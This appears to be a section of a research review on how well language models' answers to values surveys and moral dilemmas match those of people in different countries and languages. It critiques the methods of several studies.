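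The researchers also correlated GPT's answers with each nation's average answers, then compared this resemblance with an existing measure of the nation's cultural distance from the United States. Across 49 nations, resemblance and distance correlated at −0.70, so GPT resembled people less the more they differed from Americans. This mostly restates the first result, since a model that answers like Americans will tend to answer differently from people who don't. The resemblance correlated even more strongly with national income per person (0.85), which makes it hard to tell whether culture or wealth matters more. Richer countries also have more people online, and the researchers suspect that GPT's answers reflect who wrote its training text.

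Where a company is based seems to affect its models' values less than one might expect. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models with those of Chinese and American people on the World Values Survey and the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire. It reports that American values persist in the Chinese models.

### Four ways of mentioning a country

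There are several ways to prompt a model to test whether it can answer like someone from a particular country. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether these are interchangeable. They gave 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, in 13 pairings of a language with a country, such as Arabic with Jordan and Spanish with Mexico.

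One prompt contained only the question in the local language. Another added that the user came from the country. A third told the model to answer as if it came from there, and a fourth had it predict how someone from there would answer. The researchers measured improvement against the model's answer to the plain English question:

improvement = distance of the plain English answer from the country − distance of the new answer from the country

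They used the Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered answers. For the rest, they used the share of answers that would have to change.

| Model | Local language only | User is from the country | Answer as if from the country | Predict someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
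| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language alone hardly helped, and it made three of the four models slightly worse at matching the country's answers. Asking for a prediction of the country's answers worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three prompts that named a country. But the prompts changed the models' answers much more than they improved them. GPT-5.4's predictions differed from its plain English answers by 0.26 on average, but were only 0.07 closer to the country's answers.

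The models' predictions improved most on religion. They were poor on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust in India than Indians reported and failed to predict the high trust reported in China. Three of the four models improved most for Jordan, and all four improved little for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, well-known contrasts better than fine distinctions. That seems right, although plain English answers may also have been closer to these three countries' answers to begin with, leaving less room for improvement.

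Models built for a particular region did not do better at prediction. When predicting the answers of people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, the Arabic model Jais gave answers further from theirs (−0.022), while GPT-5.4 moved closer (0.114). Jais is a small model, however, so its result is weak evidence of how well a large Arabic model could do.

Even with the best prompt, the models were still about 0.27 to 0.29 away from the human answers. Much of this distance may be unavoidable. The total of 21,008 responses implies one answer per model, question, pairing and prompt, and a single answer can't match a divided population. In the invented country above, the best single answer is "sometimes", at a distance of 0.4, and a randomly chosen citizen's answer would be 0.48 away on average. To judge the models' remaining distances, we would need to know how far a typical Jordanian's answers are from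 those of other Jordanians.

Asking a model a survey question directly shows how it answers by default, while asking it to predict a population's answers shows what it has learned about that population. A model could predict Jordanians' answers well and still give Jordanian users the same advice as everyone else. A study that uses only one kind of prompt therefore can't settle questions about what the other tests.

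### Averages that match and patterns that don't

A model could match the spread of human answers to every question and still combine those answers in ways that people don't. In many countries, for example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Mean squared distance and KL divergence treat each question separately, so they can't detect whether a model's answers show this pattern.

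Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, introduced the self-correlation distance, which compares the correlations between a model's answers with those between people's answers. He treats each complete run through the questionnaire as one respondent and calculates the correlation between every pair of questions across runs. He does the same for real respondents in a country. If two questions correlate at 0.9 across runs but at 0.3 across people, the gap for that pair is 0.6. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps for all pairs.

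He gave 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech to four small models (LLaMA 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5) and compared their answers with survey data from the United States, Britain, Germany, Czechia, Iran and China. He also calculated the mean squared distance between countries, which was 0.009 for the United States and Britain and 0.069 for Germany and Iran. Taking square roots gives typical gaps of about 9% and 26% of the scale.

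When the Mistral model reasoned in writing and Libovický sampled its answers, its distance from the United States was 0.022, similar to the distance between two Western countries. With the same kind of prompt but greedy decoding, the distance was 0.188, far more than that between Germany and Iran. Reporting only one of these figures would therefore make the conclusion about whether the model's values were American depend on the choice of decoding method.

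Sampling brought models' answers closer to those of the United States than greedy decoding did in all eight comparisons of this kind. Libovický concludes that greedy decoding underestimates how well models match people. Part of the improvement could be an artefact, because averaging over many runs can make even an erratic model appear to match people fairly well. A model that answered at random would average about 0.5 on every question, which is a squared distance of only 0.01 from a country average of 0.6.

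The self-correlation distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between countries, but it was 1.62 between the Mistral model and the United States, even though the same setup had matched the averages well. LLaMA 3 matched the averages less closely (0.059) but came nearer to the human pattern of correlations (1.29). Mistral's answers to different questions were also more strongly correlated than people's are, as in a population where one opinion predicts most of the others.

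Libovický asked the whole questionnaire in a single conversation in each run, so a model could adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. Human respondents also remember their earlier answers, but a model has the exact text in its context, which may explain some of the rigidity. He also says that matching averages sometimes conflicts with matching patterns. This is true of Mistral, but across all his setups the self-correlation distance had almost no correlation with KL divergence (−0.08) and only a modest one with mean squared distance (−0.39).

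These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so larger ones may behave differently. The advice about sample size is harder to dismiss, because mean squared distance took about 100 runs to stabilise and KL divergence took several hundred, while most earlier studies had used between one and ten runs.

### Asking in the language of each country

If people who write in Polish express different values from people who write in Arabic, a model that has learned from both might answer differently in each language. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (2026), Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli tested whether a model's answers in different languages preserve the differences between countries. They gave gpt-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model, 13 justifiability items in the languages that interviewers had used in each country.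 They averaged ten runs per item and language. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by the number of people interviewed in each.

The model's answers varied between languages, but they were closest to people's answers in English-speaking and Western European countries. Moral differences between Western and non-Western countries were smaller in the model's answers than in the survey, while differences within each group were the same or slightly larger.

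The pattern depended on the topic:

- On cheating on taxes, taking bribes and similar acts, the model answered near "never justifiable" in almost every language and was stricter than most populations.
- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered around Western levels. This accounts for most of the convergence between Western and other countries.
- On political violence, which few people anywhere accept, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

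Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves on the second group of topics. In one passage they describe the model as more restrictive than people outside the West, but elsewhere they say its answers move towards Western levels, which are more accepting. The second description matches how they calculate the differences, so the first is probably a mistake.

The design can't preserve some national differences. In twelve countries and territories, from Mexico to Argentina, every interview was in Spanish, so the model's score is the same for all of them. The study is therefore a good test of whether language alone makes a model reflect a country's values, and for this model it mostly doesn't. The study doesn't show how the model would respond if a user mentioned living in Peru. The results of Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that naming a country has more effect than changing the language, at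 least in newer models.

Language models with a better command of a language don't reliably match human survey answers more closely. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared three families of models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. In Google's Gemma family, models with better language skills matched the survey answers more closely, but this relationship wasn't consistent across the families.

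### Predicting moral concerns in 48 countries

Most of these studies use the World Values Survey, much of which isn't about morality. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compares models' predictions of answers about moral values in 48 nations with data from 90,802 people. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. The respondents had rated statements about the six moral foundations, and the researchers adjusted the results to each country's mix of ages and sexes. Several versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o estimated how the average person in each country would answer. The researchers repeated every question ten times, which produced 103,680 responses, and ran similar tests with models from Meta and Google.

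The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, the preprint of the full study, also reports that the models tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity.

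This is consistent with the finding that predictions improved most for Jordan, because Wedgwood and colleagues measured how much closer a prompt brought the answers, not how close they ended up. A country that starts far away can show the largest improvement and still have the largest error. The models in the 48-nation study are also several generations old.

To check whether language explained the errors, Zewail and colleagues surveyed 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and prompted the models in those languages. The models still underestimated moral concern in non-Western countries. A questionnaire based on a different theory, which treats morality as a set of strategies for cooperation, gave the same pattern in data from 63 countries.

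In *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, an announcement from her university, UMass Amherst, Zewail says the models portray non-Western nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are". The data don't fully support this claim. If Nigerians tend to agree with survey statements more readily than Canadians do, their ratings will be higher on every foundation, and a model that didn't account for this habit would seem to underestimate their moral concern. Its estimates of their ratings would still be wrong, which is a good reason not to replace respondents with models, but it might not be underestimating how much they care. The purity result is particularly uncertain because the purity measure failed its comparability test. However, a general habit of agreeing can't by itself explain why the models err in opposite directions on care and purity,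 so they probably misjudge people's priorities as well.

### What a match with survey answers leaves out

A model that matched the survey perfectly would also reproduce its errors. Japan's low scores for care, for example, may only reflect a reluctance to give high ratings. If developers adjusted a model until it matched those scores, it might express less concern about suffering to Japanese users merely because of how respondents used the rating scale. If respondents also compare themselves with their compatriots, and this shrinks the differences between countries in the survey, a model that reproduced the true differences would score worse than one that missed them.

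Fixed answer options also cause problems. Although Wedgwood and colleagues' prompts told the models to choose a listed option even when unsure, Gemini gave no usable answer to 21% of the prediction questions, with most of its refusals in Arabic, Russian and Hindi. Its score therefore covers only the remaining questions, which may not be representative. Libovický replaced "your life" with "human life" in some questions so that models would refuse less often, but this meant that people and models were not answering quite the same question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers in moral tasks were highly sensitive to changes as small as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements can't be upheld.

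Users also often want advice rather than ratings, and a model's advice may not match its survey answers. A model that rates divorce as 8 on a scale from 1 to 10 might still urge a woman to stay when she asks whether to leave her husband. Libovický accepts that a model may support a value when asked about it directly and then write text that conflicts with it. He knows of no method that deals with this.

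It also isn't obvious that a model should match the views in its users' country. Wedgwood and colleagues say that a better match doesn't make a model morally correct. If 60% of people in a country condemn an act, a model that always gives the majority's answer will contradict the other 40%, who may be the people most likely to ask about it. Reproducing the whole spread of opinion, as Model B does, doesn't solve this, because each user would get an answer drawn at random.

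Some papers, including Vicario and colleagues' and *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), call justifiability ratings "moral judgments", which makes a match with survey answers sound more informative than it is. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) tests 20 models on World Values Survey ratings of 19 topics in 55 countries, and on a second survey, and describes the result as "moral alignment". It reports that the best models follow the survey answers closely, though less so outside the West.

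Survey items name a kind of act, such as bribery, but give few details. A model and a population can therefore both rate bribery at 2 out of 10 while disagreeing about a clerk who takes a small payment to speed up a sick child's passport. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model's answers on political violence are erratic because they depend on which kind of violence the model takes the question to mean. The item describes no particular act, so human respondents can also interpret it in different ways.

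## Whether a language model's stated values predict its judgements

If a language model's answers to a values questionnaire predicted how it judges particular cases, researchers could check its values with a few dozen questions. To test this, they compare its stated values with its choices in described situations. They often call these choices "revealed preferences", although the situations are imaginary and the choices are only text.

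### Ten models and 47 Americans

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. The models first answered the 40-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire, then 15,000 questions based on 3,000 posts by Reddit users who wanted advice about work, money, study, relationships or ethics. Each question offered four actions, each representing a different one of Schwartz's ten basic values.

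This gave each model two profiles of ten numbers. The first contains its centred questionnaire scores, and the second shows how often it chose each value's actions, minus the 10% expected from random choice. Huang and colleagues correlated the two profiles. A high correlation would mean that the values a model rated highest were also the ones whose actions it chose most often. The correlation averaged only 0.32 across the models.

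The researchers recruited 55 human participants, all born and living in the United States, through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. They completed the same questionnaire and about 110 of the scenario questions, and their two profiles correlated at 0.41. With only ten values in a profile, neither figure is precise, and the difference between them means little.

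Huang and colleagues describe the low correlations as a "knowledge-action gap" in both humans and models. But they calculated the correlations across values rather than across people, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose most Reddit problems call for talking things over, and hardly any call for excitement. Nearly everyone would then choose excitement rarely, including people who rate it highly, which would lower the correlation across values. Those people might still choose it more often than others do. Their stated values would then predict how they differ from other people, which is what matters when comparing cultures.

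### Why the models agreed with each other

On the scenario questions, any two models' profiles correlated at 0.99 or 1.00, regardless of the models' countries of origin. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues conclude that training has given models a uniform, "culture-insensitive" moral profile.

The contrast exaggerates how unusual the models are. Each person saw a given value's actions only about 43 times, so chance could easily move the share of them that the person chose by 13 percentage points. When a question came up twice, people gave the same answer only 69% of the time. The models answered thousands of questions in five wordings, which averaged out most of the noise.

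A model's values may also resemble a country's average more than one person's values, and Schwartz and Bardi found that the averages of different countries agree closely. In the new study, the average human profile from the scenarios correlated with the models' at 0.99. Since all the participants were American, the study can't show whether models fail to reflect differences between cultures.

The agreement is also only in how often the models choose each value. Two models could have identical profiles even if each chose benevolence in a different fifth of the questions.

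The answer options could have produced much of the agreement. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote them, each proposing one action per value for every post. In one post, a mother is upset that her former partner plans to introduce their three-year-old to his new girlfriend without discussing it with her first, although they had agreed to do so. The options are to use her position as a parent to insist on being consulted, propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on how much fun the child will have, or remind her former partner of the family's traditions. Many people would recommend the meeting whatever they valued most, because it deals with the problem.

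Two experts correctly identified the action that matched a given value 91.3% of the time. This shows that the options express the intended values, but not that they are equally reasonable. Models didn't systematically prefer actions written by GPT-4o or by Qwen-2.5, but both may have written better advice for some values than for others. The models closely matched the average human, as one would expect if some options were simply better advice. To test this, researchers could have people rate how sensible each action is, and then offer choices only between actions with similar ratings.

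In a second experiment, four models had to pick the action that best fitted a named value, and were right 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, which Huang and colleagues call "role-play resistance". The largest drop was 6.6%, for Gemini on achievement. But an ambitious person doesn't always choose the most ambitious action, so some of the answers counted as errors may be realistic.

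### Letting a model answer "it depends"

The format of the questions can change the result greatly. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. The models first chose between pairs of values in the abstract, then between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, developed from questions such as whether to lie to save a sick child. The study ranked the values for each task by how often each one won, and correlated the two rankings.

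When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, the correlation between its value rankings from abstract comparisons and from dilemmas was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, presumably because forced choices had filled that ranking with arbitrary answers. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. They declined so often that few choices were left for ranking the values.

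The 0.7 therefore supports the narrow claim that a model's firm abstract preferences resemble its choices when it has to choose. It provides little evidence about the comparisons the researchers excluded, and every model declined at least 48% of the abstract comparisons. A model that answers "depends" isn't necessarily inconsistent, since priorities can reasonably change with the case.

Researchers can also create a gap between a model's stated values and its judgements by comparing answers to different questions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates what a model considers right, what it predicts people would do and what it decides itself. A study that treated all three as "the model's judgement" would be mixing answers to different questions, as Trompenaars's scoring of the car dilemma does.

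### Verdicts in six languages

None of this shows whether models judge cases differently for different populations. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on moral cases in six languages. One set of cases came with the majority verdicts of native speakers of each language, so answers in Hindi, for example, were not compared with American opinions. The study scored the match between the models' judgements and these verdicts from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

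| Language | Match with native speakers' verdicts |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Models' judgements clearly fit some populations better than others, but differences in values may not be the reason. A model that understands Hindi poorly will misjudge Hindi cases even if it shares Indian values. Native speakers of some languages may also have been more divided, which would make their majority verdict harder to predict.

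The native speakers had also completed the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and Farid and colleagues tested whether their scores predicted the models' verdicts. Care scores did not significantly predict the verdicts in any language, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi no foundation's scores did. The researchers take this as a sign that models aren't adapting to each community's values. But if the models saw only the cases, and nothing about the people who had judged them, the scores could predict the models' verdicts only if people with certain values had judged certain kinds of case. It would also help to know how well the scores predicted the native speakers' own verdicts, because general values predicted very little in the Dutch studies.

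The language a model reasons in may affect its verdicts more than the language of the question does. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) varied the two separately and found that verdicts varied with the language of reasoning. Equality became more prominent when models reasoned in English, and loyalty when they reasoned in Chinese. Someone who asks in Chinese may therefore get a verdict typical of English if the model reasons in English.

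Some differences between languages may come from assumptions about facts. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared models' acceptability ratings in nine languages. The ratings differed most when a case involved an institution but left the outcome unclear. When the text stated that the institution had failed, the ratings differed no more than for dilemmas without an institution. One explanation is that models infer the outcome from what texts in each language suggest about courts or officials. If so, a model could apply the same values in every language and still reach different verdicts.

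### The morals people and models draw from stories

A model could also express different values in each language when it interprets a text freely. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) translated summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 pairings of a language with a country, into all 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people wrote down the moral, which gave 588 human morals. Seven models did the same task, instructed to answer as a native speaker from the country paired with the language. The researchers used software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning.

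Nearly all the models wrote morals that were more similar across languages than those written by people. The models also concentrated on common themes such as security and benevolence, and neglected rarer ones such as power and pleasure. Wu and Piper conclude that models show much less cross-cultural diversity than humans.

However, human morals varied almost as much within a language as between languages. Two people who used different languages wrote morals with an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised this by only 0.011, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.054). Most of the human variety therefore came from differences between individuals, and a single model has less of this kind of variety than a group of people. A fairer test would measure how much less similar morals are between languages than within one, and compare that drop for people and models.

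The participants generally preferred morals written by GPT-4o to human ones, although GPT-4o's were less varied. People may like a moral because it is general and clearly written, even if few readers in their country would have thought of it.

### Trolley problems and robots that must choose whom to help

The Moral Machine's data allow a more direct comparison between models and national differences. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, translated 460 of its dilemmas into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models. Few models matched human preferences well overall, but the match wasn't consistently worse in languages with little text to learn from. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models come closer to human preferences. However, *Agentic Large Language Models*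 (2026) notes that models tend to exaggerate these preferences, so they match the majority but don't reproduce the disagreement among people.

In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested whether models reproduce the order of countries. They asked the models whom a robot should help first, rather than whom to spare. For example, a robot in a rehabilitation centre has to choose between a chief executive and a homeless patient. Four models made 57,600 such decisions, in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico.

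In the Moral Machine, Americans had a much stronger preference for saving more lives than Japanese people did. A model that tracks this should choose the larger group more often in English than in Japanese. Ng and Kasneci checked every pair of countries in this way and calculated:

agreement = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Four countries make six pairs. If a model gets three right, two wrong and ties on one, its agreement is (3 − 2)/6, or about 0.17. Overall agreement was 0.086, close to zero. Ties were common because models often made the same choice every time. GPT-4o failed to distinguish a country from the others in 40 of its 48 sets of decisions about whether to help many or few.

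Mistral Large did better, at 0.315, so the failure isn't inevitable. Adding examples of each country's tendencies to the prompt was the only method that consistently helped. But those examples contained part of the answer, such as that people in a country often prioritise the larger number of people.

Ng and Kasneci tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, all of which newer models have surpassed. They also always listed the larger, younger or higher-status side first, so the models may simply have favoured the first option. To check for this, they subtracted the same small amount from every result and found that the order of countries stayed the same. Subtracting a constant can hardly change an order, so we learn almost nothing from this check. Jin and colleagues dealt with the problem properly by presenting every dilemma in both orders.

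Japan's weaker preference for saving more lives is also a questionable target. It comes from volunteers' decisions about whom a car should kill, and may not show whom Japanese people would want a robot to help in a hospital.

### Choosing human data for training

Developers who want a model to suit different populations have to decide which human answers to train it on. If they use survey averages, the model may learn to rate honesty as Mexicans or Koreans do and still give everyone the same judgement in the dilemma about the friend in the car. Survey averages don't show how people weigh a friend against an oath, so the model can't learn this from them.

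Giving a model a list of priorities doesn't reliably make its choices match them. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. Many models, including all the Claude models, then made choices that matched the ranking less well than before. Training changes a model more deeply than instructions do, so it might work better. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) gives models different Schwartz profiles and measures whether their answers about donations and everyday behaviour change to match. A similar test using models' verdicts on described cases would be more relevant to the advice they give.

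Oddities in the surveys would also carry over to models trained to match them. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) uses World Values Survey scores as the standard for judging models' advice on personal dilemmas in ten countries. On its scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), Japan scores 4.07 and the United States 3.52. By this standard, a model should give more individualistic advice in Japan than in the United States. Even researchers who doubt that Japanese people are especially collectivistic might hesitate to train a model to do that.

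Training on dilemmas brings the model closer to the judgements it will have to make, but the available data are poor. A model trained on the Moral Machine's data would learn mainly from young men with internet access, and would pick up preferences about gender and status that most of Bigman and Gray's respondents rejected.

Smaller collections have different limits. For *Geometry of Values* (2026), six colleagues helped to write the human-made test dilemmas, and the researchers translated their English dilemmas into four other languages with Google Translate. They acknowledge that the translations aren't adapted to each culture, so good results in Hindi would show that the training carries over to Hindi but wouldn't show that Indians agree with the verdicts.

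Case judgements still seem the better target for a model that advises people on particular problems, provided developers collect them properly. They could base the cases on problems that users bring, include many cases on each topic, and ask random samples of people in each country. Respondents should be able to say "it depends" and explain on what, because the model needs to learn which facts change their judgements. This would cost far more than using existing surveys. A cheaper option is to use surveys to find out how the volunteers in a dilemma study differ from their compatriots, and then weight their answers accordingly.

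### Judging a person, a robot and its engineers

Even perfect data on how people judge one another might be the wrong target for an AI system, because people may hold AI to different standards than they hold each other. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested this with 1,002 American adults. In their story, a runaway train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen. In one version, they judged engineers' decision to program a robot to divert it.

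| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should be done |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged diverting the train about equally permissible for the repairman and the robot, and the gap of 5.6 percentage points on what should be done could be due to chance. They were stricter when the story mentioned the engineers who programmed the robot, whether they were judging the robot or the engineers. This difference is clearest against the version with the robot but no engineers, while some of the gaps with the repairman could be due to chance. Most people approved of diverting the train in every version.

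Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. People may judge the engineers differently from the repairman because the engineers make sacrificing one person a standing policy, while the repairman makes a single tragic choice. People may also object to leaving such decisions to a machine at all. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it used a single dilemma in a single country, so the effect could differ or disappear with other dilemmas or in other countries.

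The robot does the same thing whether or not the story mentions engineers, and people presumably already know that someone programs robots. Developers who collect judgements as training data would therefore get stricter answers just by reminding people that engineers are involved. It also matters whether the question asks what is "permissible" or what "should" happen. Of the 333 people who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 still said that it should happen.

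Which judgements are relevant depends on what the model is doing. When someone asks a model whether to testify for a friend, that person will be the one acting, so judgements about what people should do are the natural guide. When a model acts on its own, such as by deciding which patient a robot helps first, its developers have set a policy for many cases at once, as the engineers did. The Moral Machine asked what a car should do, but most of the surveys and dilemmas that researchers use to assess models ask only what people should do.
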